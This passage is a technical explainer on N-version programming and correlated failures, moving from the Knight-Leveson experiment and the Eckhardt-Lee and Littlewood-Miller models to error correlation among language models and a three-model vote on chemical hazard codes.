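Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that a rigorous development process, which the experiment's student programmers lacked, would have removed most of the faults before the tests. In a later UCLA experiment with six programs, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical.

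Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. A vote compares outputs, and in their own experiment faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs had often caused failures on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not tested for independence or published failure rates. One of the critics took part in a NASA experiment with 20 programs, where a test also rejected independence. The programs failed 0.6% of the time on average and three-program votes failed 0.02% of the time, so voting again brought a large gain.

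The critics also called the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. But nobody had run a controlled comparison to see whether a stricter process reduces joint failures, so the critics' main claim remained untested. The experiment also covered only one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

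One of the reply's arguments also applies to orchestrators. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers fewer ways to differ. A detailed brief from an orchestrator reduces misunderstandings, but it may also lead separate workers to make the same mistake.

The two sides disagreed partly about what the experiment implied for practice. One version of the 1986 paper advises against N-version programming in crucial systems until more evidence is available. The wording Knight and Leveson quote in their reply limits this advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence.

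### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. This is the latent-difficulty model from the previous section, with programmers in place of repeated samples, so the chance that two randomly chosen programs fail together is again

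E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E stands for the average over inputs and Var for the variance. The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which requires every input that occurs in use to be equally difficult.

Suppose that programs fail 1% of the time on 90% of inputs and 41% of the time on the other 10%. The average failure rate is 5%, so two independent programs would fail together 0.25% of the time. The actual rate is

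0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%,

almost seven times as high. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. It raises the probability of a hard input from 10% to 82%, and with it the second program's chance of failure from 5% to 34%. The failure correlation is 0.30.

When failures are rare, a far smaller correlation is enough to raise the joint failure rate well above what independence predicts. Two programs picked at random from Knight and Leveson's 27 failed together 13 times per million tests, whereas the square of the average failure rate gives 0.5 per million. A correlation of only about 0.018 accounts for this 26-fold difference. The same correlation would have much less effect on workers that fail 5% of the time, raising their joint failure rate from 0.25% to 0.34%.

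Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which every failure falls on the same 1% of inputs. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

### Programs built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws all the programmers from one population. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) let each program come from a different method, such as another programming language or another way of testing. Inputs that are hard for method A may then be easy for method B. With a separate difficulty function for each, the chance of a joint failure is

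E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example above, suppose that B also has a 41% failure rate on a tenth of all inputs, but a different tenth from A's. Each program still fails 5% of the time, but they fail together only 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.25% under independence and 1.69% for two programs built by method A. The joint failure rate is the same as under independence if a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, which is the overlap expected if difficulty for A is unrelated to difficulty for B.

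Real data are less encouraging. In a later review, Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the planted-error experiment rather contrived.

Even if the correlation is positive, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair, because θ_A θ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B² on any input. But it can fail together more often than the better of those two pairs. For example, if programs built by method B have a 40% chance of failing on each input, they fail independently of A's programs, but an AB pair fails together 2% of the time and an AA pair only 1.69%.

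This advantage does not carry over to majority votes. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a vote among three methods can be worse than one among three programs built by a single method, even if all the methods are equally reliable. For example, suppose a set of yes-or-no questions includes three groups, each making up 5% of the total. Worker A is always wrong on groups 1 and 2, worker B on groups 2 and 3, and worker C on groups 1 and 3. Each worker is wrong on 10% of the questions. The majority is wrong on all three groups, or 15% of the questions, while three copies of A would be wrong on only 10%.

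### Agreement between language models

N-version programming used to be expensive because each extra program cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap that people now experiment with many implementations of one specification. An orchestrator can also assign the same job to models from different companies with little more effort than assigning it to copies of one model.

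How much this helps depends on how different the models' mistakes are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a conference paper, examined three sets of results:

- 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard
- 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard
- 20 models that rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions

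For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers counted how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, choosing among them at random would give 33% agreement, but pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random choice would give 13%, and the average was 42%. Every pair exceeded the chance level on Hugging Face, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

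Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions rather than the models. If one tempting wrong option draws 70% of wrong answers and the other two draw 20% and 10%, two models that err independently will still agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. The cause makes no difference to a vote, because the wrong option gets the same votes either way. But if the questions are the cause, adding a model with different training may not help, because it may choose the same wrong option.

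After allowing for the other measured characteristics, models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm. On Helm, therefore, the models' accuracy affected agreement far more than whether they came from the same company.

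Kim and colleagues conclude that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Faulty questions could produce part of this pattern. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's errors because it makes few others.

Using different companies' products also doesn't guarantee different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

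For the résumés, the researchers measured each model's error as its rating minus a human rating. The errors of two models of average accuracy had a correlation of about 0.65, and the effect of coming from the same company was too small to distinguish from zero. This correlation probably overstates how much the models' errors are related, because any quirk in the human rating affects both differences in the same way.

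The multiple-choice measure covers only cases where both models are wrong, so an orchestrator also needs to know how often that happens. Suppose it gives the same question to two models and, like the A310, treats a disagreement as an alarm. With the failure rates from the earlier example, each model is wrong 5% of the time and both are wrong 1.69% of the time. If they give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, a shared error goes undetected on about 1% of questions. The comparison catches 80% of the first model's errors and raises a false alarm on 3.5% of its right answers. If the failures were independent, the same comparison would catch 97% of the errors.

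### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A much newer test shows that a mixed panel can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tested 15 models, without internet access, on questions that legal experts had checked. On 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top. A vote among all 15 reportedly reached 84.3%, which would mean 19 more wrong answers than Gemini alone.

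The vote counted all models equally, but a vote can be accurate even when the individual voters are weak. A vote among fifteen independent voters, each right 70% of the time, is right 95% of the time, even if all the wrong votes go to the same option. Unless most of the models were near the bottom of the range, many of them must have chosen the same wrong answers.

For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was reportedly right, so a selector could score no higher than that. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore can't show that the panel's answers contained more knowledge than Gemini's.

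Subagents usually write reports instead of picking options, and the models did much worse on free-text answers, where none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct, as graded by a language-model judge that the researchers checked against human experts.

### Choosing models by the information they add

If the most accurate models tend to share their errors, the best panel may include a weaker one. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* treats this as a problem of choosing k models from a larger pool for yes-or-no questions. The preprint proves that picking the k most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. Otherwise the value of another model depends on those already in the panel. Let Y be the right answer, X_j the new model's answer and E_j whether that answer is wrong, and let X_S and E_S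 be the same for the current panel S. If the models' errors do not depend on whether the right answer is yes or no, the new model adds information equal to

I(Y;X_j) − I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S).

The first term is what the new model reveals on its own, and the second subtracts what its answer has in common with the panel's. The third is less intuitive, because it counts a relationship between errors as an advantage. A numerical example helps. Take a model that is wrong 20% of the time, on questions where yes and no are equally likely. Its answer provides 0.28 bits of information, where one bit would settle the question. A second model with the same accuracy then adds:

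| Second model | Both wrong | Information added |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on the same questions | 20% | 0 bits |
| Wrong independently | 4% | 0.18 bits |
| Never wrong on the same questions | 0% | 0.32 bits |

In the last case the two errors are strongly related, and the relationship is useful: whenever the models agree, they must be right.

A majority vote can fail to use this kind of information. In the example with three groups of questions, two workers are wrong whenever the three disagree. A rule based on this pattern would choose the lone dissenter's answer and always be right, while the majority is wrong 15% of the time. The preprint therefore uses a rule that picks the most probable answer given the models' known error patterns.

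Because testing every possible panel would take too long, the proposed method adds one model at a time, always the one that contributes the most information. The researchers report that it consistently beat the most accurate models on medical exam questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews, with the same number of calls. On one medical question, three of the four models were right in a panel of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, whose average accuracy was 72%. A panel made up mostly of GPT models got it wrong despite averaging 81%, though this is one chosen question and doesn't show how often this happens. The method needs questions with known answers to estimate how errors coincide, and an orchestrator may not have any that resemble its real work.

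Kim and colleagues also found that mixing models helped. They simulated a job market in which companies used language models to rank applicants, and compared the results with human ratings. The companies hired the best applicants least reliably when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did better when each picked its own model at random, which leaves average accuracy unchanged and so isolates the benefit of variety. They did best with recent models from five different developers. These models made more similar errors than models picked at random, but in this market their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

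## Three models reading chemical hazard records

A joint test shows how often a panel's vote fails, but somebody has to build the panel first. The preprint *More Agents, More Reliable?* estimates a vote's failure rate from separate tests of each model, then compares the estimate with the votes the same models produced.

The pipeline in the study looks up a chemical's hazards. A user enters a description of the molecule, and one agent finds the substance's page in the European Chemicals Agency's database. Another agent turns the page into images. A third, the safety agent, reads the images and returns the hazard codes on the page. For example, INRS's *Acétone* (2018), a French safety sheet, lists three codes for acetone: H225 (highly flammable liquid and vapour), H319 (serious eye irritation) and H336 (possible drowsiness or dizziness). An answer is right only if its codes match the agency's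 record exactly, so an answer that omits one code is counted as wrong.

The researchers tested only the safety agent. They gave it saved copies of the pages, so the first agent could not mislead every voter by finding the wrong page. The three models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model of the kind organisations run on their own computers. Each model read the pages of nine substances ten times. The substances were 1,1,1-trichloroethane, acetone, ethanol, methanol, nicotine, vitamin D3, aspirin, paracetamol and the drug clozapine. Three of the 270 calls, all to Gemini, failed because of server errors, which left 267 valid runs.

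Two of the substances have a single hazard code, and no model failed on either. On the seven substances with more than one code, GPT-5 mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70.

The vote keeps each code reported by a majority of the models that answered. This tolerates more errors than a vote on whole answers. If one model leaves out H225 and another leaves out H319, each code still has two votes and the combined answer is right. The vote failed in 1 of 70 runs on the harder substances.

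### The voter as a floor

Let θ_V be the chance that the voter itself fails, for example by counting wrongly, and Φ the chance that at least two of the three models fail. The system fails if the voter fails, or if the voter works but two models have failed:

θ_sys = θ_V + (1−θ_V)Φ.

If the models fail independently with probabilities a, b and c, then

Φ = ab + ac + bc − 2abc.

The raw failure rates on the harder substances are 0%, 10.1% and 42.9%, which give Φ = 4.3%. All of that 4.3% comes from Gemini and Qwen failing together. Counting every such case as a system failure is cautious, because the two models might leave out different codes.

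Extra models can reduce Φ but not θ_V, the voter's failure rate, so the system always fails at least as often as its voter. The researchers assumed a θ_V of 0.1% for their main results and did not measure it. An orchestrator that merges written reports does the same job as this voter, and probably fails at it more often than a program that counts codes.

### The beta-factor method

To allow for shared failures, the researchers use the beta-factor method from reliability engineering. Like the common-shock model of correlated votes, it assigns a fraction β of each part's failures to a common cause that disables all the parts at once, and treats the rest as independent.

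Suppose two valves each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. With β = 5% the figure is 0.06%, and with β = 12% it is 0.13%. Nearly all these joint failures come from the common cause, so an error in β changes the prediction almost proportionally.

Such mistakes seem to be common. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It proposed values of 11% to 20% for different groups of safety equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. Earlier predictions for redundant systems may therefore have been too optimistic.

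The beta factor method is simple because it ignores partial failures. It recognises only failures of single parts and failures of the whole group, according to the American nuclear regulator's handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (NRC, 2025). American plant operators now typically use a more detailed model, but the handbook still describes the beta factor as useful when data on common causes are scarce. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of it for redundant software in nuclear plants because such data are scarce. This version requires all the parts to have the same failure rate.

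The three models in the hazard study have very different failure rates. A cause that makes all of them fail can't occur more often than the strongest model's failures, so the researchers set the rate of shared failures to

θ_c = γ θ_min,

where θ_min is the strongest model's failure rate and γ is the fraction of it due to the common cause. They treat the remaining failures as independent. Since GPT-5 mini hardly ever fails, γ has little effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 changes the vote's predicted failure rate from 3.6–6.2% to 3.6–7.2%.

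Correlation could still matter here despite this small change, because γ leaves out the combination most likely to defeat the vote, in which the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, fail together while GPT-5 mini is right. Based only on their separate failure rates, Gemini and Qwen could fail together in anywhere from 0% to 10.1% of runs on the harder substances.

The version that Shorthill and colleagues use lets a part belong to several groups, each with its own common cause, so it would cover this case if it also allowed unequal failure rates. If half of Gemini's failures had a cause that also affected Qwen but not GPT-5 mini, Gemini and Qwen would fail together 7.1% of the time instead of 4.3%.

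### Intervals instead of single values

GPT-5 mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, but its true failure rate is unlikely to be exactly zero. Bayesian estimation avoids a result of zero by combining the test results with a prior, which is the assessor's belief about the failure rate before the tests. With few tests, the choice of prior can change the estimate considerably. The study therefore uses HIP-LLM, which runs the calculation with a set of priors and reports the range of results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*.

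Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads in 3 of 10 tosses. With a prior equivalent to two earlier heads and two earlier tails, the estimated chance of heads is 5/14, or 36%. If the assessor allows one to three earlier heads and one to three earlier tails, the estimate ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29% to 43%. The published table has a narrower range, 31% to 38%, which doesn't match those priors.

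These intervals show how much the estimate depends on the prior and leave out chance variation in the tests. Qwen's interval for the harder substances is only 42.3% to 43.7%. But even if all 70 runs were independent, 30 failures would be compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 55%.

HIP-LLM also pools evidence between groups of inputs. Although no model failed on the single-code substances, the upper limits for that group are 7.6% for GPT-5 mini, 11.5% for Gemini and 13.7% for Qwen. The limits differ mainly because a model's failures on one group raise the method's estimate of its failure rate on the other.

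Estimating an overall failure rate also requires an operational profile, the mix of inputs that the system meets in use. The researchers assumed that 20% of requests concern substances with a single code and 80% those with several. Based on its raw test results, Qwen would fail on 34% of requests with this mix and 9% if the shares were reversed. When the researchers let the single-code share vary from 5% to 35%, the vote's predicted interval widened from 3.6–6.2% to 2.9–6.7%.

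Usage records would not directly supply the real mix, because the groups depend on the number of codes in the right answer, which the system doesn't know when a request arrives. The researchers suggest sorting requests by something visible in advance, such as molecule size.

### Predicted and measured results

The failure rates in this table assume the 20/80 mix, a voter that fails 0.1% of the time and independent failures. The last column is the product rule for ten requests, (1−θ_sys)^10.

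| System | Failures, one code | Failures, several codes | Estimated failure rate | Chance of ten right answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% | 69–99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% | 26–42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 34–38% | 1–2% |
| Vote, predicted from the models | – | – | 3.6–6.2% | 53–70% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% | 60–89% |

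The vote did much better than Qwen and better than Gemini, but showed no gain over GPT-5 mini. It made three times as many calls and failed once, while GPT-5 mini never failed. The predicted interval for the vote lies almost entirely above GPT-5 mini's, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

According to the formula for Φ, a vote among three independent voters fails less often than its best member only if that member's odds of failing are greater than the product of the other two members' odds. On the harder substances, Gemini's odds of failing are 7 to 62 and Qwen's are 30 to 40. Their product is 0.085, or a failure rate of 7.8%. Voting with these two would therefore help a model that fails more than 7.8% of the time, but the upper end of the interval for GPT-5 mini's failure rate on these substances is 2.6%.

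A less reliable voter would also remove most of the advantage over Gemini. If the voter failed 5% of the time, the system's predicted failure rate would be 8.3–10.8%, compared with 8.2–12.6% for Gemini alone. The two would break even at a voter failure rate of 4.9% using the lower ends of these intervals, and 6.9% using the upper ends. If the voter failed 10% of the time, the system would do worse than Gemini at both ends.

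The researchers suggest that a person, instead of the voter, could decide whenever the models disagree. They did not test this, but at least one model disagreed with the others in 37 of the 70 runs on the harder substances, so the reviewer would have to read more than half of those pages.

### Why no joint failures occurred

The two intervals for the vote overlap, but the one based on the vote's own results is lower. Both come from the same runs, so comparing them checks their consistency but doesn't predict new results. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently on the harder substances, they would be expected to fail together in about three of the 70 runs, but they never did.

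The cautious treatment of the vote does not explain the gap. Every time Gemini failed, it returned no codes, and every time Qwen failed, it left out one code. If both had failed in the same run, the code Qwen left out would have had only GPT-5 mini's vote, and the system would have failed as the formula assumes.

The failures were concentrated on a few substances. The published counts imply that Qwen failed in all ten runs on three of the seven substances and in none on the other four. All seven of Gemini's failures were on a single substance. Because of this clustering, the results do not justify concluding that the two models have different weaknesses, or that voting works better than independence predicts.

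Whether the models failed together therefore depended on whether Gemini's one difficult substance was also among Qwen's three. If it was equally likely to be any of the seven, there was a 4/7 chance, or 57%, that it was not, and then there would be no joint failures. Otherwise there would be seven. The expected number is three, as independence predicts, but exactly three could not have happened because the failures were clustered by substance. Seeing no joint failures is hardly evidence for or against correlation, since that outcome had a 57% chance.

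Repeating the runs added little information about other substances. Gemini and Qwen ran at temperature 0, so a repeated request would tend to produce the same answer. The researchers acknowledge that the intervals are too narrow because the estimates treat every run as an independent test.

They also repeated the analysis with each substance counted once. GPT-5 mini then failed on none of the seven harder substances, Gemini on one and Qwen on three. The interval for the vote's predicted failure rate widened to 4.8–41%, and the interval for GPT-5 mini's to 0.4–34%. These intervals are too wide to show whether the vote is better or worse than its best member.

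The researchers picked the nine substances by hand, not at random, which further limits the result. The substances' hazard codes are public, so the models may have learned some of them in training. The prompt told the models to use only the page, but nothing could enforce that, so part of the test may have measured memory instead of reading.

The vote failed only once, for a reason the formula leaves out. In one run on acetone, Gemini's service returned an error three times, which left two voters. Qwen omitted a code that GPT-5 mini reported, and the system dropped it because one vote out of two is not a majority. Gemini lost 3 of its 90 calls overall. If lost calls and Qwen's failures are independent, they coincide in 3/90 × 30/70, or 1.4%, of runs on the harder substances. That is 14 times the failure rate the researchers assumed for the voter, although an estimate from three lost calls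 is very rough. Keeping every code that either remaining model reported would have given the right answer for acetone, but it would also keep any false code from either model.
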